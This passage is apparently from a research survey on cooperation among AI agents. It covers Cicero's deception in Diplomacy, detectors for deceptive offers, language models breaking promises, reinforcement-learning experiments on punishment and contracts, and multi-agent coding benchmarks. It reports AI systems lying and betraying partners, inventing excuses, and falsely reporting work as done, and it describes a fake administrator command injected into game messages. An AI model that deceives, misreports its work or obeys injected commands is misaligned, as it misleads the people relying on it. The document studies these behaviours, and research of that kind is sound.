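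Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people, who were not told they were facing a program. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they achieved this by making its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partner".

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) disputes this account using transcripts of the games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England against any invasion there. When England believed this promise, Cicero let Germany know that the attack could begin. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero had made its plan with Germany before reassuring England. In other cases it broke earlier agreements. After a ten-minute technical failure, it also told a player that it had been on the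 phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's design helps explain how it could break promises and make false statements despite its training. Cicero updated its plan after every message it sent or received, so a promise could match the plan when Cicero made it and conflict with the plan a few minutes later. The planner supplied intents only for the current turn. Intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people, so a promise about next year's moves was not based on anything Cicero had decided. Intents also covered only moves in the game, so they did not constrain what Cicero said about other subjects, such as phone calls or a girlfriend.

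Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect relationships over the course of a game. This casts some doubt on the claim by Park and colleagues that Cicero engaged in "premeditated deception" when it misled England, at least if the phrase implies planning a lie for its later effect. But Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which doesn't require such planning.

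Even the filters could contribute to deception. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. When Cicero intended to betray someone, an honest message would have given the plan away, so the filter rejected every candidate and Cicero stayed silent. On the next turn, it often apologised for not seeing the player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it picked up this excuse from human players, who often give it after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same person.

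The transcripts show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured this in 24 new games between people and copies of Cicero. Their software extracted the moves players promised in messages and compared them with the moves they played. To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before negotiation and checked whether the player switched to a move that someone else had suggested.

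| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word less often than people did. The comparison is rough, because about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were false alarms. The software also looked only for specific moves, so it would miss a false promise of alliance, an invented excuse or a strategic silence, the kinds of deception that Cicero's training did least to prevent. "Largely honest" therefore fairly describes what Cicero said about its immediate moves, but not its conduct as a whole.

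The human players were poor judges of which messages were lies. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people, but recognised only five of the 45 lies they told one another. They knew that some of their opponents were programs, which may have made them more suspicious.

### How much Cicero gained from talking

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. Its success evidently did not come from persuading human players, since people were about twice as good at persuading each other.

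Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, they sent ordinary English messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of communication gained a player an estimated 0.2 supply centres over random messages, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. The researchers conclude that Cicero relies more on strategy than on communication.

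The agreements in Kramár and colleagues' experiments were binding and specified exact moves, which may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the large gains they found. Their agents could plan around a partner's move without any risk of betrayal. Cicero could only send non-binding messages, and its planner had already learned from human games how players tend to coordinate. The two results suggest that communication helps much more when players can rely on the agreements it produces.

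### Recognising a deceptive offer

Sanctions come after the damage, so a player would benefit from detecting a false promise before acting on it. This is difficult partly because lies are rare. *PU-Lie* (2025) describes a standard dataset of more than 17,000 messages from human Diplomacy games, in which senders marked only about 4.5% of the messages as deceptive. A detector that labeled every message truthful would be more than 95% accurate without detecting a single lie.

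Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, look for offers that are too good to be true. Suppose player j asks player i for a certain move and promises one in return. Player i can accept or refuse, and player j can keep the promise or break it. A player who refuses or breaks the promise follows its own plan instead. The researchers use Cicero's value function to estimate the players' prospects, u_i and u_j, in each case, and calculate three quantities:

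$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bait} &= u_i(\text{accept, keep})-u_i(\text{refuse, keep}),\\
\text{switch} &= u_i(\text{accept, keep})-u_i(\text{accept, break}),\\
\text{edge} &= u_j(\text{accept, break})-u_j(\text{refuse, break}).
\end{aligned}$$

The bait is what player i gains by accepting j's offer if j keeps its promise. The switch is what i loses if it accepts and j breaks the promise. The edge is what j gains from i's acceptance if j always meant to follow its own plan. A small neural network uses these three numbers and the wording of the message to predict whether the message is a lie.

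In a test on 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, the method flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal that the software could evaluate. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 55% of the lies when asked directly, but it flagged nearly half of all messages. Fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies, which is barely better than flagging at random. Larger models may do better.

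On a second set of games, human reviewers confirmed 73% of the offers the new method flagged as deceptive. A flag could prompt a player to look again at an offer, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the offer is honest. The method also depends on a program that plays Diplomacy well enough to estimate the value of each move, and most negotiations outside games have no equivalent.

### General-purpose language models at the board

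Language models can now play the full game without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. They then used a language model to compare what four other models promised with the moves they made next, over eight games per model. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2.

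The models broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's unit. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that models break the promises that would restrict them most. Incompetence could explain part of the difference, since the models often gave invalid orders, especially when trying to support a unit. The automated judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and its results were only moderately consistent across repeated runs. These percentages also can't be compared directly with Cicero's, which are shares of all messages rather than of promises.

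In a separate test, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey which method of persuasion to use. Lying and sincere apology worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, while a fake administrator's command inserted into the message succeeded 31% of the time. Mistral Small, a small model, played all the targets, so other models may be harder to fool.

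Negotiation did not always improve a model's results. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scoring scale when neither could negotiate, but by a statistically insignificant 0.65 when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that negotiation also lowered the results of an earlier OpenAI model, o1, and attributes this to the volume of messages the model had to handle. On these explanations, o3 may have passed up territory to keep its word, whereas o1 may simply have planned worse.

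None of these models had trained on the game. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two large runs in which the language model Qwen3-235B learned Diplomacy through reinforcement learning. The model received 1 point for each supply centre it gained and lost 1 for each centre it lost. It also received 0.02 points for each message it sent while players were planning moves, so fifty messages earned as much as capturing a centre. It received no points for telling the truth or keeping its promises.

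Performance improved in only one of the runs. Automated analysis of that run suggested that the model's tendency to propose pacts to players it secretly planned to attack had changed during training. Yan and colleagues tested this by asking another language model to tell early samples of play from late ones, with and without a hint about false pacts. The hint did not significantly improve its accuracy (p = 0.65). The run therefore provides no firm evidence that training for victory changed how treacherous the model was.

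## Experiments on sanctions, reputation and contracts among reinforcement learners

In the Diplomacy experiments, researchers wrote the rule that made agents punish broken contracts. Reinforcement learners can instead learn when to punish, whom to deal with and which contracts to accept, but designers have nearly always had to help them. The experiments with these learners, most of which date from 2017 to 2023, use small simulated games where each agent has its own reward.

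### Dilemmas played out over time

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced games in which cooperation and defection are whole policies, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, where a player cooperates or defects with a single move. A warehouse robot, for example, has to cooperate or defect through a long series of turns, stops and lifts. Agents in a sequential social dilemma therefore have to learn how to carry out cooperation and defection as well as which to choose.

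In the game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. A collected apple grows back after a fixed time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but the shooter has all the apples to itself until the other agent returns.

Each agent learned separately, treating the other as part of its environment. After 40 million steps of training, agents were fairly peaceful where apples grew back quickly. They fired much more often where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time.

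To find out whether Gathering was a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful agents from the rich environments and aggressive ones from the poor environments and made them play each other. Let R be the average score when both are peaceful and P the score when both are aggressive. When the two types meet, the aggressive agent gets T and the peaceful one gets S. The game is a social dilemma if

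$$R > P,\qquad R > S,\qquad 2R > T+S,\qquad\text{and}\qquad T > R \ \text{ or } \ P > S .$$

The last condition gives agents a reason to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). Most versions of Gathering that met the conditions had both, which makes them prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets.

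These four numbers don't measure how hard each policy is to learn. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples. They had the opposite effect in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more if both are close by when one of them catches the prey. There, larger networks made the wolves cooperate more, because hunting together is the harder skill.

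Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also defected more readily, whereas in the theory of repeated games patience makes cooperation easier to sustain. In Gathering, attacking a rival takes time now and brings extra apples later, so it is worth more to a patient agent. The agents apparently never learned to deter each other with later punishment, as grim trigger does.

### Learning what a group punishes

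In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn from other agents' punishments which behaviour their group disapproves of. In one game, agents earn points by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. The river contains two kinds of pollution, and apples grow faster the more one kind outnumbers the other. If the agents clean both equally, no apples grow. The group therefore has to settle on one kind to clean, and some agents have to clean while others eat.

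An agent turns the colour of the pollution it last cleaned and turns grey when it eats, so a grey agent is usually a free rider. Agents can zap others at short range. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards deducts 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps.

Whenever an agent has the chance to zap another, the system publishes what it saw and whether it fired. Each agent uses these records to train a private neural network, its classifier, which estimates the probability Ψ that an agent seeing a given scene would fire. The agent's own zaps then earn it an extra reward or penalty:

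$$\text{extra reward for a zap} = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if } \Psi \ge 0.5,\\ -\beta & \text{if } \Psi < 0.5. \end{cases}$$

An agent that does not zap is neither rewarded nor penalized. In the main experiments, the penalty β for a zap that went against the group's habits was twice the reward α for one that fit them. Vinitsky and colleagues call this design the classifier norm model. It gives agents a motive to punish whatever the group punishes, but leaves the group to determine what that is. Henrich and Boyd's explanation of why punishment persists relies on a similar human tendency to conform.

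The extra reward produces a bandwagon effect. Early in training, agents fire more or less at random. Suppose they happen to hit grey agents slightly more often than others. The classifiers learn this pattern, agents start earning extra reward for zapping grey agents, and the pattern grows stronger, which makes free riding less rewarding.

In the river game, groups with the norm model were better at choosing one kind of pollution and earned more in total, counting the losses from being zapped but not the extra reward. In a second game, sixteen agents plant berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more common it is. Half the agents prefer to eat red berries and half prefer green. With the norm model, the most common colour filled more than half the patches on average, and total earnings were again higher. Agents with the model zapped at least as much as agents without it,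 and in the river game they zapped more. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that groups did better because agents used their zaps differently.

However, the bandwagon effect can lead a group to adopt a poor rule. Some groups settled on blue berries, although no agent preferred blue to red or green. This illustrates, in learning agents, Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour.

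Groups using the model did best when agents learned from the full public record of zaps. When agents learned only from zaps they had seen themselves, groups did worse, but still better than without the model. The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps, because when training continued, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop committing an offence, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops classifying it as an offence.

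### How a pointless rule can help

Agents also need practice at punishing. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a game where eight agents look for berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, the value of each berry it collects drops to 1 point. By then it has eaten many others, so it is hard to learn which one caused the drop. In groups without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison.

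Other groups had a rule against eating the poisonous berry. An agent that ate one received a mark that all the others could see. When one agent zapped another, the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, the attacker also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Leaving aside the time it takes, zapping therefore raised an agent's score on average only if more than four in seven of its targets were marked. Zapping a marked agent still lowered the group's total by 20 points. Even so, once agents had learned to punish offenders and then to avoid the poison, these groups earned more than those without rules.

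A third set of groups had the same rule plus a pointless one that marked agents for eating a particular harmless berry. For a time midway through training, these groups earned the most. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and the advantage over groups with only the useful rule was statistically significant in two of them after correction for multiple comparisons.

The pointless rule created more offenders early on, which gave agents more practice at chasing and hitting them. This skill is the same whichever rule the offender broke. Agents then learned to avoid the poison more quickly because enforcement was better. The researchers checked this explanation by taking agents from different stages of training and placing each in an empty room with one marked agent. Those that had trained with the pointless rule were quicker to punish the marked agent.

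A payoff table can't show this effect, because in one, every player already knows how to punish. But the benefit lasts only while the agents are learning, and a group that already enforces its useful rule well has little to gain from a pointless one. Köster and colleagues also supplied the rules and what they call a "hefty" reward for enforcing them. They say their experiment does not prove that punishment would arise without such a reward.

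### Punishing partners and punishing strangers

In Köster and colleagues' game, an agent always lost points for punishing an innocent agent. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, also studied unjust punishment, in which agents punish cooperators. They compared *direct punishment*, where an agent punishes its own partner, with *third-party punishment*, where it punishes an agent for what happened in another pair's interaction.

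Direct punishment made cooperation more common, and it worked better when agents could also choose their partners and see their reputations. Third-party punishment led to a higher final level of cooperation. Agents that could use both kinds reached the highest level in the fewest rounds of training. But groups that used direct punishment earned significantly more in total.

The most cooperative group can earn less than other groups because punishment destroys points. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, two players earn a total of 4 points if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If a punisher gives up 1 point to remove 3 from another player, the group loses 4. A single punishment cancels the gain from turning two defecting pairs into cooperating ones. Researchers who report only how often agents cooperate will miss this loss.

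Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that when agents compete for partners, an agent may punish cooperators to damage their reputations and look better by comparison. Whether this helps the agent depends on how much reputation it loses by punishing unfairly.

### Reputation and choice of partner

Reputation alone has worked less well with learners than theory might suggest. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe an experiment in which independent learners played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a central reputation system. A stability analysis had predicted that the system would support cooperation, but the agents settled into inefficient equilibria.

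Learners did better when they could choose their partners. Anastassacos and colleagues (whose work Dasgupta and Musolesi also summarise) let agents select partners by reputation for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to prefer partners that had cooperated, and cooperation emerged. Reputation matters immediately when agents choose partners, because an agent that has defected finds it harder to get a cooperative one.

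In that experiment, an agent's reputation was only its most recent action. Dasgupta and Musolesi object that an agent could cooperate now and then to attract a good partner and exploit it next time. Suppose an agent alternates between cooperating and defecting, with the same payoffs as before. After cooperating, it finds a cooperative partner, defects and gets 3 points. It then has to cooperate to restore its reputation, and gets 2 if its new partner cooperates and 0 if not. If q is the chance that this partner cooperates, the agent averages (3 + 2q)/2 points, compared with 2 for steady cooperation. Alternating therefore earns more if more than half of partners cooperate with an agent that has just defected. Learners that avoid recent defectors would make alternating worse than steady cooperation, but a longer record would be a safer defence.

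Agents also need to tell one another apart. McKee and colleagues studied people and reinforcement learners in a river-cleaning game similar to the one described above. The learners had a built-in concern for their reputation. Both groups cooperated well when players could recognise one another and poorly when they were anonymous. Köster and colleagues note that the learners ended up taking turns at cleaning, as the people did, although the game allowed other solutions, such as dividing the river into territories.

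### Paying learners to cooperate

A designer can add a planner, an agent whose only task is to set incentives, instead of relying on the players to punish each other. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained one in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*. It watches two learners play and adds to or subtracts from their rewards to maximize the sum of their original rewards.

The planner's payments don't directly affect that sum. They only change what the learners learn. Baumann and colleagues therefore have the planner look one learning step ahead. Learner i has a setting θᵢ that determines how often it cooperates, and updates it by

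$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta_i \nabla_i\,(V_i + V_i^{p}),$$

where Vᵢ is its expected reward from the game, Vᵢᵖ its expected payment from the planner, ηᵢ the size of its learning steps, and ∇ᵢ the gradient with respect to θᵢ. If V is the players' total reward from the game, the planner adjusts its own settings in the direction

$$\sum_i \eta_i\,\bigl(\nabla_p \nabla_i V_i^{p}\bigr)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_i V .$$

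The factor ∇ᵢV measures how the total would change if learner i cooperated more. The other factor measures how changing the planner's settings would alter the learner's next step. The planner therefore increases the payments that push learners towards a higher total.

Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents have both greed and fear as reasons to defect. They have only fear in the stag hunt and only greed in Chicken, where exploiting a cooperator gives the highest reward but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. Each learner started with a 25% chance of cooperating. The table gives the average probability of mutual cooperation after 4,000 rounds, and after another 4,000 with the planner switched off.

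| Game | No planner | With planner | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation survived the planner's removal in the stag hunt because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium there, and the learners only needed help to reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma they soon went back to defecting, and in Chicken the results varied widely between runs. However, keeping the planner required little intervention. At first it rewarded cooperation, but once cooperation was common it switched to penalising the rare defections, so the total rewards and penalties it gave fell towards zero.

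In the main tests, the planner had unusually good information because it could calculate exactly how each learner would respond. When it had to estimate this from observed play, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in Chicken, but stayed at 96% in the stag hunt.

The method also struggled in a sequential game. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, tested it on the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that other agent 2 points. If both agents take coins of either colour, they average zero. With the planner, the pair earned somewhat more than zero in five training runs, but the amount varied greatly, and one learner ended up well below zero. Baumann describes the training as brittle.

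A planner also needs authority over all the players. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang and colleagues gave the planner's role to the players themselves. Each agent can reward the others and learns to do so in ways that increase its own reward, taking into account how the rewards it gives will change what the recipients learn. It rewards others for helping because their help benefits it, and it has no reason to care about the group's total reward.

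*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) studies games whose rewards change, which can make a fixed incentive ineffective. For example, a bonus of 1.5 points for cooperating is enough if an agent would gain 1 point by defecting, but not if that gain rises to 2.

### Contracts that learners propose and accept

Payments can also be binding from the start. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a contract before the game begins. The contract specifies how much reward agents will transfer to one another, depending on what happens. If every agent accepts, the transfers apply automatically throughout the game; otherwise, they play without a contract.

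These contracts change only the rewards agents receive, whereas the Diplomacy contracts restricted their moves. In a river-cleaning game, for example, a selfish agent wouldn't agree to spend all its time cleaning, but it may agree if another agent gives it some reward for each piece of waste it removes. The other agent gains too, as long as the extra apples are worth more than the reward it gives up. Voluntary gifts don't have the same effect, since an agent that has already received help does better to keep its reward. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that gifts can't change a game's Nash equilibria.

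They also prove a stronger result for contracts. Suppose the agents can see everything, one fixed agent makes the proposal, and it can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. According to the theorem, every subgame perfect equilibrium then gives the highest possible total reward W*. An agent will refuse any contract that leaves it worse off than the value V⁰ it expects without one, so the most that proposer i can get is

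$$W^{*} - \sum_{j \ne i} V_j^{0} .$$

The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that penalises every departure from the best joint plan and charges the others for signing. Because it keeps the entire gain, it has a reason to make the total as large as possible. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, W* is 4 and each player gets 1 without a contract. The proposer therefore ends up with 3 points and its partner with 1, which is no more than the partner would get if both defected. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the total can fall short of the maximum when several agents make proposals, although that arrangement might seem fairer.

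Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem appears to conflict with Tewolde and colleagues' finding that players may reject every contract in equilibrium. The difference seems to come from how players respond to an offer. Christoffersen and colleagues assume that an agent accepts any contract that makes it better off, so their theorem is best read as a result about agents that don't refuse merely because they expect others to refuse.

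Experiments with two, four and eight agents compared contracts with three alternatives, which were selfish agents trained separately, agents that could give gifts, and a central controller trained to maximise the total reward. Each contract had one adjustable number, such as a payment between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste. In the prisoner's dilemma, ordinary reinforcement learning with contracts reached the highest possible total reward, while selfish learners and gift-givers did much worse.

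Ordinary training often failed in the larger river-cleaning games. Early on, agents didn't know how to respond to a contract, so the proposer couldn't tell good contracts from bad ones and might settle on the wrong terms. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two phases. Agents first played under randomly chosen contracts and learned what each was worth to them. The researchers then froze this behaviour and trained the agents only to propose, accept and refuse contracts.

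With two-phase training, contracts beat both selfish learning and gifts in nearly all the sequential games, and did at least as well as the central controller. The exception was a two-agent harvesting game, where there were enough apples for both agents and selfish learning did best. Contracts sometimes beat the controller, because it has to choose every agent's action at once and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. This reflects a limit of how the controller was trained, since no contract can raise the total above what an ideal controller would achieve.

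One game shows why payments are sometimes essential. An ambulance is stuck behind slower cars at a merge and loses 100 points per step, while each car loses 1. The group does best if the cars let the ambulance through, but the cars lose time by doing so. With contracts that let the ambulance compensate the cars, the group did far better than selfish learners.

### What the designers supplied

In all these experiments, agents learned to use a device that somebody else had built. The table compares what the designers provided.

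| Study | Information | Enforcement | Built-in motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Each agent's own view | None | None |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Public record of punishments; colours showing recent work | Other agents | Reward for punishing as the group does |
| Köster and colleagues | Marks on rule-breakers | Other agents | Reward for punishing marked agents |
| Baumann and colleagues | Players' moves and learning | Planner | Planner seeks the highest total |
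| Christoffersen and colleagues | Everything the contract depends on | Automatic transfers | None |

Only the first study gave agents no help, and there aggression spread when apples were scarce. The other designs all have a built-in way to tell who did what, either through colours and marks or through the simulation's record of every action, which lets a contract charge the right agent. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a contract can work without a record of actions if one can always tell from the resulting state who deviated.

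Contracts require the most external infrastructure, including a reliable record and a way to collect payments, but they work with purely selfish agents. Someone also has to choose terms that capture the problem, which Christoffersen and colleagues did by hand for each game. The norm model needs no such terms and no central enforcer, but every designer has to build in a motivation to punish. Second-order free riding would therefore return as a design choice, because a firm that left this motivation out of its own robot could save the time spent on punishing and still benefit from the order that its rivals' robots maintain.

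## Experiments on language-model teams with a common goal

Networks trained from scratch needed thousands of games to agree on what a single bit meant. Language-model agents start with a common language, so they can describe a plan, ask a question or make a promise in their first message. But developers have mostly trained them to work alone or with a human user rather than in teams.

Language models' prior knowledge helps them work with unfamiliar partners, whereas the codes that Chauhan and Bera's agents learned seldom worked with new partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tested coding agents on three cooperative games. In Overcooked V2, a cooking game, and Yokai, a memory-based card game, they set the best scores so far for play between agents that hadn't trained together. In Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only a few hints, agents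 specially trained to coordinate scored higher when playing with each other, but the coding agents did significantly better when the partner was an unrelated Hanabi program.

### Two programmers, one codebase

Programming together is harder because the partners' work has to fit into one product. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on a private copy of the code, but it can message its partner at any time. A program then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass, so neither agent gains by spoiling the other's work.

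The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The researchers checked that the two features in each task can coexist, but their own separate solutions conflict when merged in 77% of tasks. They also gave both features to a single agent for comparison. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, no messages | Two agents, messages |
|---|---|---|---|
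| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 15% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 3% | 5% |

Pairs of the two best models completed little more than a quarter of the tasks, while one agent working alone completed nearly half. Splitting a job might make it harder for people too, but in a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for agents. Weak programming isn't the main cause of the agents' failures, since pairs of the best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

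On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each new agent adds another feature that has to work, but the decline was steeper than it would be if features succeeded or failed independently. In that case, 68.6% with two agents would imply about 57% with three and 47% with four.

### What the messages achieved

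Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which prevented some clashes but did not raise the final success rate. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20% of tasks when they could talk and 14% when they couldn't, and Claude pairs on 17% and 12%. Khatua and colleagues then applied more forgiving merge methods to the failures, including a small model trained to repair trivial clashes. These methods fixed the kind of problem that messages had helped to avoid, and the advantage disappeared. For the two best models, the finding that messages did not help therefore depends partly on the scoring.

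Pairs that exchanged a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for pairs that did not. This is only a correlation, but it held at nearly every level of difficulty.

Agents that agreed on where to edit often still failed to agree on what to write. One task used Jinja, a library that fills in text templates and can group items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different. The other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. The second agent reported that the first option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the mistake, and the task failed.

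### Three kinds of failure

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause. In 42% of them, an agent knew what its partner was doing but acted as if it didn't. In a typical case of duplicated work, one agent warned its partner that their changes would clash if both added a rule for recognising a certain type of identifier. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that rule. The merged code kept the partner's version, which was wrong.

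Another 32% involved broken commitments. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported with a tick that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the promise and could not inspect the other copy to verify it.

The remaining 26% were failures to communicate. In one case, an agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer, so both agents continued with assumptions that might not match.

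The agents in CooperBench gained nothing by breaking promises, unlike Diplomacy players, who can win territory that way. Sanctions work by removing such a gain, so they would be a poor remedy here. An agent that forgets a promise or wrongly believes it has kept one needs somebody to check its work. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the relevant code into their messages and test the combined version before declaring it safe. They also suspect that training makes the first kind of failure more likely, because developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't verify, while an agent with a private copy of the code has to rely on what its partner tells it. They did not test this explanation.

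### Newer models and shared workspaces

In May 2026 the benchmark's developers repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5. CooperBench (2026) gives results for the full set of tasks, and CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* covers more arrangements on 50 of those tasks.

| Arrangement | Full set | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | – | 13 |
| One agent, both features | 56% | 24 |
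| Two equals with a shared code repository | 51% | 28 |
| A lead and a member with a task list and shared notes | 61% | 31 |

With messages alone, GPT-5.5 pairs still completed only about half as many tasks as a single agent, much as GPT-5 pairs had. They did far better when they could see each other's code, which suggests that the improvement came more from the shared workspace than from the newer model. When the developers removed the shared notes, which agents used to pass code to each other, the lead and member completed 15 tasks instead of 31. Without the task list, they completed 20. Without a formal system of requests and replies, they completed 35, though a difference of four tasks in 50 could easily be chance.

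When two agents with equal roles shared a repository, 32% of pairs copied each other's work until they had identical code, often with only one of the features. A lead agent avoids this by merging the two contributions itself, but that takes longer, and the whole task fails if the lead makes a mistake.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks are defective, usually because the hidden tests require something the description leaves out. For example, one description asks for two file formats, but the tests require a third. Without these tasks, GPT-5.5 scores 66% as a single agent, 59% as two equal agents and 74% as a lead and a member, so the ranking stays the same. On 47 sound tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26 and two equal agents completed 13.

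Relic is a system for turning lessons from teamwork into enforced rules. Agents propose a rule after repeated trouble, for instance that nobody may change a shared interface without a review and a fresh test. If the team adopts it, the software assigns the reviewer and can block a change that lacks the required evidence. Two Opus 4.6 agents with Relic completed 28 of the 47 tasks and the single agent completed 26, a difference too small to tell which did better.

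A separate experiment by Du, Zhang and colleagues is more informative about agreements. It gave established rules to agents that had never worked with the old team. These agents passed 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% when they could read them and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. The confidence interval for the benefit of enforcement is wide, from 0.7 to 15.6 points. If the effect is real, binding rules can help even agents with no temptation to cheat, because enforcement catches steps they would otherwise skip.

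### Swarms

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) studied larger groups. Some of its experiments involved rival sellers or incompatible tasks, but several gave every agent the same goal. In one of these, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each agent had the same instructions and its own virtual machine, and they could share ideas on a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and another agent decided which flaws were new and real.

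With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws, while agents searching independently found 21. But the swarm used 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents, so it found almost thirteen times as many flaws in total but only about three times as many per token. Roughly half of the swarm's finds were also outside the core code, and the independent agents were limited to that code. Counting only flaws in core code, the swarm found about five per million tokens and the independent agents about three, which Anthropic considers comparable.

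The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so using both would have found more than using either alone. The swarm's agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but they were also free to choose where to look. Measuring how much their communication contributed would require a comparison with a swarm that had the same freedom but no forum.

Agents in this search could ignore each other's mistakes. In another experiment, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, where one agent's code depends on another's. Agents submitted changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into the shared version. The researchers measured how many of these the swarm merged and how much the agents worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a share s_f of file f, its code-sharing score is

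$$\frac{\sum_f s_f\,(1-s_f)}{\sum_f s_f}.$$

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18. One that wrote half of each scores 0.5, and one that worked only on its own files scores zero.

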